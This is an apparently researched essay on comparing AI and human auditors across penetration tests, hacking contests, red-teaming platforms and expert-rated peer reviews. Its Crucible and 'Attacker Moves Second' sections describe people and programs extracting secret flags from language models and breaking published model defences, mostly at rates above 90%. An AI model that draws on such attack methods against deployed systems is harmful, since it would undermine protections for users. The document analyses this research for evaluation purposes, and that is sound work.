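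The gap between A1 and A2 is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to Claude Sonnet 4 having more security knowledge than GPT-5, but A2's supervisors also changed, and the two models finished only 4.2 points apart in CyAgent. Each configuration was run only once, so luck may also account for part of the gap.

A1 cost $18 an hour, the figure given in the paper's abstract. A2, the configuration that came second, cost $59 an hour, compared with about $60 for an average salaried penetration tester in the United States. Both agent prices cover only model fees. They exclude the time of the research team member who watched the agents throughout and could stop them, and of the IT employee who monitored the network.

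### One network and two runs

Lin and colleagues say that their sample is too small for meaningful hypothesis tests. A simple calculation shows how small. Suppose ARTEMIS were no better or worse than a randomly chosen professional from the same pool, so that its two runs were like two extra participants. The chance that at least one of them would finish in the top two of twelve is

1 − (10/12 × 9/11) ≈ 32%.

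The headline result, that an agent outperformed nine of ten professionals, would occur about one time in three even if the agent were only typical of the professionals. The result is still evidence that ARTEMIS was not far below professional standard.

A single run is also weak evidence of what an agent can find. In a November 2026 test by A Security, an Israeli company, several models each made three runs to find planted flaws in web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, one model, GLM 5.3, found 86% of the flaws per run but missed different ones each time, and its three runs together found them all. The company sells a product of this kind and the test had no human participants, but there is no obvious reason for agents to vary less from run to run on a live network.

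Preparation was unequal on both sides. P1, who won, did a good deal of reconnaissance on the public part of the network before receiving the virtual machine, which may have added more than the 16 points that separated P1 from A2. The researchers compared P2's recorded session with ARTEMIS's work and used the analysis to design a second version of the ARTEMIS scaffold. If the ranked runs used that version, its design drew on a competitor's work on the same target.

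The IT department knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked. An agent that runs eight tasks at once may be easier to spot than a patient human, in which case active defence would have hindered it more. The test was also shorter than most penetration tests, which last one or two weeks.

### What each side missed

Eight of the ten people found a critical flaw that gave control of Windows machines through a graphical web page, but neither ARTEMIS run did. The agent works through text commands, and when it reached that page it reported minor configuration faults and moved on. Working through text commands helped it elsewhere. Both runs got into an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers could not open it. The people gave up on that server when their browsers failed, so ARTEMIS found a weakness that all ten had missed.

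The strongest professionals tended to investigate further after a first success, while ARTEMIS usually filed its report and moved on. SC Media describes a similar contrast in another test, where an agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls without finding a flaw that a human analyst found in about five minutes. But people also abandon leads. P2 noted a promising directory server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS assigns a sub-agent to each lead as soon as it appears.

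The researchers then gave A1 hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, at five levels of detail and with up to two hours for each. A1 found all four at least once. The researchers infer that A1 could carry out the work but had failed to recognise where to look. The *AuditBench* agent similarly failed to form the right hypothesis from evidence it already had.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

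The ten people found 49 distinct flaws between them. Most of the people found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. When so many flaws turn up only once, there are probably more that nobody has found, and researchers can estimate how many from the overlap between auditors.

The method comes from ecology, where it is called capture-recapture. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second sample. If many animals in the second sample have tags, the population is probably small. Software engineers use the same reasoning. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which one team reviews the code and leaves the flaws it finds unfixed, then a second team tests the same code to see how many of those flaws it also finds.

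Suppose one auditor finds 12 real flaws and another finds 10, and four appear on both lists. The second auditor has found 4 of the first auditor's 12, or a third. If those 12 are a fair sample of all the flaws, then the second auditor has found about a third of everything, and since that third is 10 flaws, the total is about 30. In general,

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of flaws on both. The lists contain 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The estimate also gives each auditor a recall, 40% for the first and 33% for the second, without an answer key. It is a rough figure, because one shared finding more or fewer would change the total to 24 or 40.

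The estimate is too low when some flaws are easier for every auditor to find. Suppose the target has 65 flaws, 5 easy and 60 hard. Each auditor finds four of the easy ones. The first also finds 8 hard ones and the second finds 6, so their lists again have 12 and 10 entries. If the auditors work independently, they will share on average 4 × 4 / 5 = 3.2 easy flaws and 8 × 6 / 60 = 0.8 hard ones, for a total of four. The formula again gives 30 flaws, which implies that 12 are undiscovered, but the true number is 47. The estimate is wrong because easy flaws make up a third of the first auditor's list but only 5 of the 65 flaws in the target, and the second auditor was likely to find them too.

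*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of reports on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found that the chance of rediscovery varies significantly with the type of flaw, and that people rediscover severe flaws more often. The flaws that remain may therefore be milder on average, although severe flaws also earn higher rewards, so people search for them more.

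The two ARTEMIS runs show the bias. A1 has five valid findings, counting its two reports of default passwords as one, and A2 has nine. Judging by the titles in the appendix, both runs found the default passwords and perhaps also a flaw in the network's file shares. The formula gives 5 × 9 / 1 = 45 flaws if only the passwords match, or about 22 if both findings do. Both estimates are lower than the 49 flaws that the human testers had already found, although the human list may divide flaws more finely. Two runs of one scaffold have the same blind spots. Neither could use the graphical page, so both missed the flaw behind it and the estimate doesn't account for it.

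Pairing a person with an agent reduces this problem but can introduce the opposite one. If the flaws that are easy for the person are hard for the agent, and vice versa, their lists overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high. The formula is usually said to give a lower bound, which therefore holds for two similar auditors but is less safe to assume for two very different ones.

False reports also inflate the estimate, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. If two of the first auditor's 12 findings were false, the right calculation would be 10 × 10 / 4 = 25. Someone must also decide when two reports describe the same flaw. According to *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), the method is unusable for fuzzing, in which a program feeds software varied inputs until it crashes, partly because it is often unclear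 whether two crashes have the same cause. On a live network, the flaws found by the first auditor must stay open until the second has finished, and few IT departments would agree to that for a critical flaw.

### Tests with newer agents

The models in ARTEMIS date from mid-2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 agents and professionals on one live network. Only about 12% of the papers surveyed in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) compare agents with people.

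People and an AI agent have attempted the same capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. RAND, an American research organisation, gave the challenges to people of varying skill, half of whom had access to 2025 chatbots. Nearly all the participants failed the harder challenges, with or without AI, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the 4.6 versions of Sonnet and Opus. The people had been given eight hours, while Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

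The agents clearly beat these participants. But the participants were novices and technically minded users, only some of whom had a background in security, and nearly all of them failed, so the test can't show how a professional would have compared. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress that a different model had left in the target system. Unless the researchers reset the target completely, a later auditor in such a test has an easier task than an earlier one.

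The strongest recent result comes from a test that did not compare AI with human testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. But the network had no active defenders, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended.

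This makes it unlikely that ARTEMIS's scores describe what current agents can do, but it doesn't show where a current agent would rank among the ten professionals. AISI's models had one goal, to take control of one part of the network, whereas the Stanford-led study rewarded finding many different flaws and reporting them accurately. Success in a simulation also may not carry over to a real network. Incalmo, which found nothing at the university, had reached its target in 37 of 40 laboratory environments, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026).

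Anyone repeating the comparison would also have to choose the agents' budget carefully. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. Each time the computing power available to a run was multiplied, performance rose by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. An agent's rank among the professionals could therefore depend on how much its operators spent.

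## Evidence from competitions and platform records

The penetration-testing study recruited ten professionals and gave them all the same network. Competitions and public training platforms record the results of hundreds or thousands of people, but those people decide which problems to attempt, what tools to use and when to give up. The results therefore depend on who used a method and on which problems, as well as on how well the method works.

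### The Crucible records

Crucible is a free platform where people practise attacking AI systems. In most of its language-model challenges, users try to extract a secret string, called a flag, from a model, and the platform automatically checks whether they have succeeded. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 such challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which built the platform.

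Users did not say whether they were typing by hand or running a program, so the researchers inferred it. They grouped attempts into sessions, each covering one user's work on one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. They counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in any minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They trained a classifier on these clear cases and on 159 sessions they had labelled themselves, then used it to find likely automated sessions among the rest. Two language models then judged the sessions it found. The judges often disagreed, with Claude 3.7 classifying 580 sessions as automated and GPT-4o classifying 881. The researchers accepted a session as automated if either judge did, and they acknowledge that this probably includes some manual sessions.

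Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of automated user-challenge pairs and 47.6% of manual ones. A pair counted as automated if it included any automated session, even if the user also typed by hand. The success rate was 76.9% for the 160 purely automated pairs and 63.1% for the 187 that mixed both methods.

The paper's abstract gives 5.2% as the share of users who employed automation, but it is the share of pairs (347 of 6,627). "Automated" means only that a person ran a script or seemed to. The labels don't show whether a language model decided what to try next, so the study compares two ways people work and is at best indirect evidence about automated auditors.

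### How task choice can produce a gap

A difference of 22 points can arise even if automation makes no difference at all. Suppose that both methods succeed 80% of the time on an easy challenge and 20% of the time on a hard one, but that people use them on different challenges:

| | On the easy challenge (80% succeed) | On the hard challenge (20% succeed) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sessions | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74% |
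| Manual sessions | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44% |

Automation appears to be 30 points better overall, but comparing the methods within each challenge would show that it is no better on either.

Mulla and colleagues published that comparison for Crucible. Automated pairs had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, a result the example above could not produce. But many of these comparisons rest on little data. Judging by the rounded shares in the paper, 17 of the 30 challenges had fewer than ten automated pairs, and the researchers warn that some had only one or two automated solves.

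If manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges as automated users and kept their own success rate on each challenge, they would have solved about 48%. They actually solved almost exactly that share, so by this estimate the choice of challenges explains almost none of the gap between the two groups.

Two unusual challenges, *popcorn* and *deeptweak*, affect the estimate. No manual pair solved either, and together they account for 38 automated pairs but only 21 manual ones. In the other 28 challenges, automated users solved about 71%, roughly 23 points more than manual users. Automated users favoured somewhat easier challenges, which explains roughly 6 points of that gap. Manual users attempting the same mix would have solved about 54%, which leaves a gap of about 17 points.

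### Why skill still matters

Comparing success rates on the same challenge does not control for differences in skill between the people who automate and those who type by hand. Suppose experts solve a challenge 80% of the time and beginners 40% of the time, whichever method they use. If experts make up 80% of those who automate but only 20% of those who type by hand, the automated success rate is 72% and the manual rate is 48%. These rates are close to the real result, even though automation has no effect in this example and everyone attempts the same task.

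Nobody knows the true proportions on Crucible, but a difference in this direction is likely because writing a script takes programming skill. In addition, 41.1% of the platform's users never solved anything, and many of them may have been casual visitors.

Persistence is an even bigger problem, because the labels partly depend on it. A person who tries four prompts and leaves counts as a manual failure by definition. One user of a script on *popcorn* failed 613 times before succeeding, and few people would type that many requests by hand. The data can't show whether that persistence is a benefit of automation or a trait of people who automate.

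The labels can also bias the comparison against automation, because a script that finds the answer within ten requests looks manual. Mulla and colleagues also point out that people who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes have little reason to write a program, so quick successes tend to be manual.

An analyst could adjust for skill using each person's record on other challenges, but this corrects only for differences that appear in the record. Randomly assigning people to methods would also account for unrecorded differences.

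### The same defences, attacked by a program and by a crowd

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues had a program and a crowd attack the same targets. They tested 12 published defences for language models, and the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. Against each one, Nasr and colleagues used whichever of their methods they thought most likely to work, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

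The human contest covered five of the defences and ten models. Contestants saw the models only under pseudonyms, and the organisers did not tell them that a defence might be in place. Each task had a defended and an undefended version. The top prize was $8,000, and whoever found the shortest working attack on a challenge won a further $200.

Only three of the more than 500 contestants attempted all 29 shared scenarios. The best of them beat the search program by 75% to 69%, and the other two did worse than the program. This comparison could have excluded stronger contestants who skipped even one scenario. The three were also unusually committed, so the two lower scores are weak evidence of how a typical contestant would perform.

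Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why such comparisons are hard. An average over all contestants mixes experts with beginners and people who simply submit over and over, so it can understate what a competent attacker would achieve. The resources needed for each attempt also differ greatly, so a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person yet finish sooner or find more breaks.

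The contest's results show that the success rate per submission can be a poor measure of how easy a model is to attack. PromptGuard, one of the defences, is a filter that tries to detect and block attacks, so it should not make a model easier to attack. Yet 8.9% of submissions against Grok 4 succeeded with the filter and 1.5% without it. The success rate was higher with the filter for five of the six models tested.

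The most likely explanation is that the two versions attracted different submissions. For instance, contestants competing for the shortest attack may have resubmitted shortened versions of attacks that already worked, and each success would raise the rate. On another task, the success rate against GPT-5 rounded to 0.0%, with and without a defence. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless report that people succeeded in every case they evaluated, so this contest can produce figures of both 0% and 100%.

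### Per attempt, per hour, per dollar

On Crucible, automated users had a higher success rate than manual users per challenge but a lower one per attempt. They solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for manual users. The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. These must be averages per user-challenge pair, because 868 automated sessions of that size would contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole data set. Automated users therefore made about 680 attempts for each challenge they solved, and manual users about 17, which gives success rates per attempt of about 0.15% and 6%.

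Neither calculation is wrong, because they answer different questions:

| Success measured by | Question answered | What can distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Task, with unlimited tries | Will this kind of attacker get in eventually? | One side gives up sooner |
| Attempt | Who gets in with the fewest queries? | Cheap attempts, and resubmission of attacks that already work |
| Hour | Who gets in first? | Breaks counted as work, and failed runs left out |
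| Dollar | Who finds more for the same money? | Unpaid labour, and the cost of building the tool |
| Best participant | Can anyone on this side do it? | One side has more entrants |

Success per attempt matters when the target limits queries or when defenders watch for repeated probing. A developer testing its own model before release usually faces neither constraint and cares more about whether a successful attack exists.

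Comparisons of solving time depend on how time is measured and averaged. Mulla and colleagues measured from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including any breaks. On a challenge called *whatistheflag4*, manual solvers took 321.4 hours on average and automated solvers took 0.6, so automation was over 500 times faster. Elsewhere the paper reports 3.9 minutes for manual solvers of the same challenge and 25.8 for automated ones. These figures are apparently medians, and by this measure manual solvers were nearly seven times faster. Most manual solvers must have finished within minutes, while a few came back days or weeks later and raised the average.

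The same problem affects the claim in *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) that AI agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. The paper tested 12 language models on 70 Crucible challenges. On one called *turtle*, people averaged 1,296.5 hours and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 8.9 minutes. The human average would mean 54 days of nonstop work, so it is almost certainly calendar time, measured as in the earlier paper. It also comes from four solvers. The 8.9 minutes is the time for the one run in ten that succeeded and excludes the nine that failed.

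Agents can also be scored by the share of runs that succeed or by the number of challenges solved in at least one run. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39 of the 70 challenges at least once and GPT-4.5 solved 34, but GPT-4.5 succeeded in 36.9% of its runs and Gemini in 34.3%. This is partly because Gemini had ten runs at each challenge and GPT-4.5 had about five, so Gemini had more chances to solve each one. Counting challenges solved at least once is closer to testing a human who plays until the challenge is solved, while the success rate per run is closer to testing a human allowed a single sitting.

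A weaker agent can cost less per success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost an average of $6.70 per run and succeeded in 46.9% of runs, or about $14 per success. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.13 per run and succeeded in 16.9%, or about $0.77 per success. But in ten runs at each challenge, Flash solved only 27 challenges, while Claude solved 43. Additional runs of Flash would find the easy flaws cheaply but might never find some of the hard ones.

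Contests make human labour look cheaper than it is. The prizes for the top seven finishers in Nasr and colleagues' contest total $14,600, or less than $30 per participant. No company could hire 500 testers at that price. Most contestants work for nothing in the hope of winning, so dividing the prize money by the number of breaks understates the cost of having people do the same work.

### Contests reported in 2026

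The largest comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest run in November 2025 by Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking competitions. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted at least one of its 36 challenges. People oversaw the AI teams, so these teams were not fully automated. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but the advantage shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5% of each group.

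Much of the AI teams' overall advantage comes from the larger share of human teams that solved nothing. About 73% of AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human teams. If the 3.2 ratio covers the same teams, AI teams that solved anything solved only about twice as many challenges as human teams that did (3.2 × 46 / 73). Connecting an agent to the platform takes some technical ability, whereas a beginner can easily enter a human team.

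*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. However, 958 of the 1,078 teams were human, so the best team would have been human about 89% of the time even if the two groups had been equally good. The result does show that at least one human team could solve every challenge the AI teams solved, as well as three that no AI team solved.

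Counting only the best results can overstate AI performance too. In the live contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, the strongest of 12 agent configurations solved 12 of the 17 challenges and would have placed second. The typical configuration solved three or four, though a third of the configurations used a deliberately weaker model. Agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time. The humans were mostly students, and many of them used an AI assistant that the organisers provided, so the contest had no purely human baseline. The claim that the best agent needed a fifth of the time compares its running time with elapsed contest time, which included the hours when people ate and slept.

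A percentile rank also depends on which teams are counted. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that in a 2025 contest between AI and human teams, the best AI team finished in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but only in the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. That team appears to have been an agent called CAI. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by CAI's developers Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel, lists it as 21st overall and sixth over the first three hours. In a second contest, with harder competition, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th of 8,129 teams, which put it in the top 11%.

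In July 2026 a fully autonomous agent competed as a special guest in the final of Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul, and finished 18th in the general division, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) reports that more than 3,300 people had competed for months for a few places in that final. Finishing 18th in such a highly selected field is weak evidence of how the agent would rank among ordinary professionals, and the result covers only one agent in one contest.

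In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. This gap may reflect self-selection, since strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) reports that the company itself says its findings do not establish that AI caused better performance. The median solve came 26.1 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026, but the challenges, the entrants and their preparation also changed between those years.

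Agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags in that contest, but this share doesn't measure how much of the work AI did, because people can submit flags that agents found and agents can finish work that people had nearly completed. The top scores on an open leaderboard no longer provide a human baseline, since most of the leading teams have agents, unless the organisers keep a separate division for people working without AI and can enforce the ban.

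## Expert panels that rate each finding

Unlike an auditing game or a capture-the-flag contest, a submitted scientific paper or a newly trained model has no answer key. Researchers can still compare auditors on such targets if they split every report into single findings and have qualified people rate each one. They can use the ratings to estimate precision but not recall, because nobody rates the flaws that every auditor missed.

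Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used this method in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* to compare human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Their panel of 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms.

### Three questions about each criticism

The human reviews were the official ones, which the journals had made public. The researchers split them into separate criticisms, following each reviewer's bullet points, numbering and paragraph breaks. The AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, in versions available in December 2025. Each model worked as an agent that could read the manuscript and its supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so the agents couldn't look up the finished paper or its reviews, although the models' training data may have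 included some of both.

A scientist from the paper's own subfield then answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Raters had to answer no if they had the slightest doubt.
2. Is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for instance) or not significant?
3. Does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

Raters who judged a criticism incorrect skipped the questions about significance and evidence, and those who judged it correct but insignificant skipped the evidence question. The significance score therefore covers only correct criticisms, so a reviewer's incorrect criticisms don't lower it. The study also reports a combined measure, the share of criticisms that got full marks for correctness, significance and evidence.

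| Reviewer | Criticisms per review | Full marks per review | Share with full marks | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 10.4 | 5.0 | 48.2% | 7.7% |
| Lowest-rated human | 7.6 | 2.2 | 36.2% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 60.0% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 53.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 4.2 | 2.2 | 50.2% | 18.1% |

The shares are averages over papers. The counts per review are the study's totals divided by its 109 sets of ratings, since 27 papers had two raters.

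GPT-5.2 received full marks on a larger share of its criticisms than each paper's top-rated human reviewer did. On the papers that both reviewed, the difference was 11.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 20.3. The smaller leads of Claude and Gemini could be due to chance. All three AI reviewers did better than the lowest-rated human.

The AI reviewers' criticisms were incorrect more often than the top-rated human's, but their correct criticisms were more often significant, which compensated for the errors. GPT-5.2 and Claude also scored slightly higher on evidence.

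The raters' comments help explain both results. They complained most often that AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for publishing too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but the rater explained that CERN keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to release it. AI reviewers also reported things as missing that were in the paper. Claude said an air-quality study ignored a known bias in its climate models, but the authors had described a procedure to correct it. But raters praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading source code. One rater doesn't regularly read the code because it takes too long.

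Reviewers rank differently by the number of useful criticisms they made than by the share of their criticisms that were useful. The top-rated human made about five criticisms per review that earned full marks, twice as many as GPT-5.2, which made about as many as the lowest-rated human. But the researchers limited AI reviewers to five criticisms per review, so an AI could have reached five only if every criticism earned full marks.

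### The effect of a limit on length

The human reviews had no limit on criticisms and averaged 8.8. Suppose a human reviewer makes nine criticisms, five significant and four minor. That reviewer scores 5 out of 9, or 56%. Under the AI reviewers' limit of five, the same person would submit only the five significant ones and score 5 out of 5.

Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers and argue that averaging by paper removes the asymmetry. Averaging stops long reviews from counting more than short ones, but it can't remove the advantage of leaving out one's weakest points. In the example above, the human's score for that paper is still 56%.

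Nobody knows how the human reviewers would have done with a limit. If the top-rated humans had kept five of their criticisms at random, about 2.4 would have received full marks, and matching GPT-5.2's 60% takes three. A reviewer with five good points among ten could reach three with even a modest sense of which ones matter.

The instructions differed too. The researchers told the AI reviewers to report only significant problems, to put the most important first and to submit nothing if they found none. They also warned the AI reviewers that experts would check every claim. Journal reviewers often list typos and suggest clearer wording because authors find this helpful, but such remarks can't get full marks on this scale.

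The instructions may matter more than the limit. The team later raised the limit from five to 15 for a newer model, GPT-5.4. Its reviews grew from 3.6 criticisms to 7.4 on average, and the share with full marks rose slightly, from 94% to 95%. An AI judge gave those marks, and AI judges can favour AI-written criticisms, so both percentages may be too high. Still, the model didn't pad its reviews under the higher limit. A fair comparison would therefore give people the same instructions as well as the same limit.

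### What the raters knew

The raters knew which reviews were AI-generated, because their rating sheets labelled those reviews "AI Reviewer 1", "2" and "3" and included a question about how they compared with the human reviews. The raters would have recognised the AI reviews by their format even without the labels, since every AI criticism had a claim followed by quotations and a comment on each, while a human criticism appeared as a single paragraph.

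This could have biased the ratings in either direction. A scientist who distrusts AI may look harder for mistakes, and one who expects little of it may be impressed. The format also affects the ratings. Quotations from the paper make a criticism look well supported, which helps the AI reviewers on the third question. They may be at a disadvantage on the first question, because a detailed claim can be wrong in more ways. One human criticism only asked whether the authors would advise using certain methods, which can hardly be incorrect.

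How the raters chose the top-rated human also affects the comparison. After rating all the criticisms of a paper, the same scientist picked the best and worst human reviews. Someone who happened to mark a review generously was probably also more likely to pick it as the best, which raises the top-rated human's score. But the raters chose by overall quality, and a thorough review can be the best of three and still have a low share of criticisms with full marks, because it includes many small points. The top-rated reviews were longer than the lowest-rated ones.

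The top-rated human for each paper is the best of at most three people recruited by an editor, so this isn't a best-human baseline either. At least one paper had a single human review, which must have counted as both the best and the worst.

When the raters judged whole reviews, GPT-5.2 no longer had a clear lead. They rated its review as good as or better than the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, and worse in the other 51.4%. Based on this study, an editor might choose GPT-5.2 to get a review with few wasted words, but would have no clear reason to choose it to get the most useful review overall.

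### What overlap means for a panel

Editors usually want several reviewers because each may notice something different. To measure how often reviewers raise the same points, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms of the same paper. Two criticisms counted as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. After they corrected for GPT-5.4's errors, about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers and 5% of pairs from a human and an AI reviewer.

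The difference in length exaggerates this contrast. If two reviewers have two points in common and each makes four points, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 12.5%. If each makes nine points, 2 of 81 pairs match, or 2.5%. At the average lengths in the study, 21% amounts to nearly four similar pairs when two AI reviews are compared, and 3% amounts to between two and three when two human reviews are compared.

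Comparing panels of three is more informative. On the 53 papers with complete data for three reviewers of each kind, 24% of the AI panel's criticisms matched nothing from the other two AI reviewers, compared with 45% for the human panel. AI reviewers do repeat each other more, but the difference is far smaller than seven to one.

In the study, an estimated 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised an issue that no human had raised. About 82% of these were correct and 48% got full marks. So roughly one AI criticism in eight was new and got full marks, or about one for every two AI reviews.

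How much does another AI reviewer add? A single one raised 26.9% of the points in the human reviews, about as many as a second human did with a review twice as long. If three AI reviewers each had that chance of raising a point, independently of one another, together they would raise

1 − (1 − 0.269)³ ≈ 61%.

The three AI reviewers actually raised 46%, about what two independent reviewers would raise. Part of the shortfall would occur even with independent reviewers, because some points are easier to notice than others. The same problem distorts estimates of undiscovered flaws. The three models came from different companies, and three runs of one model might overlap even more, but the study had only one review per model and paper.

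The researchers then simulated mixed panels and counted the criticisms that got full marks and came from only one panel member. Panels of three humans produced 3.9 such criticisms per paper. Replacing one human with an AI reviewer left the number at 3.9, replacing two lowered it to 3.5, and replacing all three lowered it to 1.8.

This count puts the all-AI panel at a disadvantage, because a serious flaw that all three reviewers found adds nothing to its total. For each paper, the three AI reviewers made 7.5 criticisms that received full marks, of which 5.7 matched another reviewer's. If each shared point appeared two or three times, the panel found roughly four different useful points, compared with roughly seven for three humans by the same calculation. The all-AI panel still comes second, but it wrote only half as many criticisms as the humans.

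### Experts who disagree, and experts who are wrong

A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The two raters agreed on correctness for 86% of them, on evidence for 88% and on significance for only 60%.

Much of the 86% agreement could be due to chance, because the raters considered nearly all the criticisms correct. Two people who each approved 89% of the criticisms at random would agree about 80% of the time. The two scientists both called 36 criticisms incorrect and disagreed about another 129. When one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

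The finding that AI reviewers are more often wrong rests on these judgements. Random disagreement between raters is more likely to hide a difference between two groups than to create one, so noisy ratings probably don't explain the gap. But a bias against AI-written reviews could have created it, and if two raters shared that bias, their agreement would not reveal the bias.

Agreement also can't show whether raters are right. Researchers can test this by hiding items with known answers among the rest. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this with PhD-level specialists who checked claims in long research reports written by AI. The specialists had proposed the research questions themselves, in fields where they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing them. The researchers had inserted an error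 into four of every five test claims, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification.

Working without help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. If answers were scored only on whether a claim was supported, rejecting every claim would have scored 80%, because most of the claims were false. On the same assumption, the specialists caught between 51% and 76% of the inserted errors and missed at least 24%, even though they were working in their own fields and had money at stake.

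The 60.8% figure may not apply to the scientists who rated reviews, because they judged criticisms of a paper they had in front of them, whereas the *DeepFact* specialists had to search the wider literature. The review study had no hidden tests, so its raters' accuracy is unknown.

Huang and colleagues then had AI agents challenge the existing verdicts. An agent that disagreed had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided whose argument was better. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The researchers conclude that experts are much more reliable when they judge arguments than when they label claims alone. The specialists also had more chances to reconsider each claim and better evidence each time, so the switch to judging arguments may explain only part of the improvement.

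This procedure could bias comparisons between people and AI, because an agent's accepted challenges change the answer key before the researchers score that agent. If the agent persuades the specialist to accept a wrong answer, it gains a point for its mistake. On the hidden claims, the agents' arguments mostly led specialists towards the truth, which offers some reassurance, but this may not hold for kinds of error that the researchers didn't think to insert.

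### Why agreement with experts is not precision

Some studies count how many of an AI auditor's findings appear on a list of flaws that experts have already found. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong with this method. Their tool, BenchGuard, uses AI models to look for faults in benchmarks, such as instructions that contradict the program that grades the answers. They tried it on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Independent experts had already revised 17 of these tasks, and the researchers divided the revisions into 24 separate issues.

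The best single model identified 13 of the 24 issues (54.2%). Five models together identified 20 (83.3%) for less than $15. The pooled figure counts an issue as found if any of the models reported it, so it doesn't reflect the work of reading the models' 383 findings, many of them duplicates.

Of those 383 findings, 272 matched none of the experts' revisions. Precision would be 29% if all 272 were false alarms, but some were real. In one task, the reference solution discards two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models reported this problem, which the experts had missed, so it counts as five unmatched findings. For this reason, Tu and colleagues call their measure a "human alignment rate, not true precision".

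The researchers reviewed the unmatched findings and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real faults, or five after merging duplicates. Counting all 24 as real would raise precision to 35%. Most of the rest were warnings about scoring, debatable scientific choices or minor requests for clarification. Whether these are false alarms depends on what counts as a flaw.

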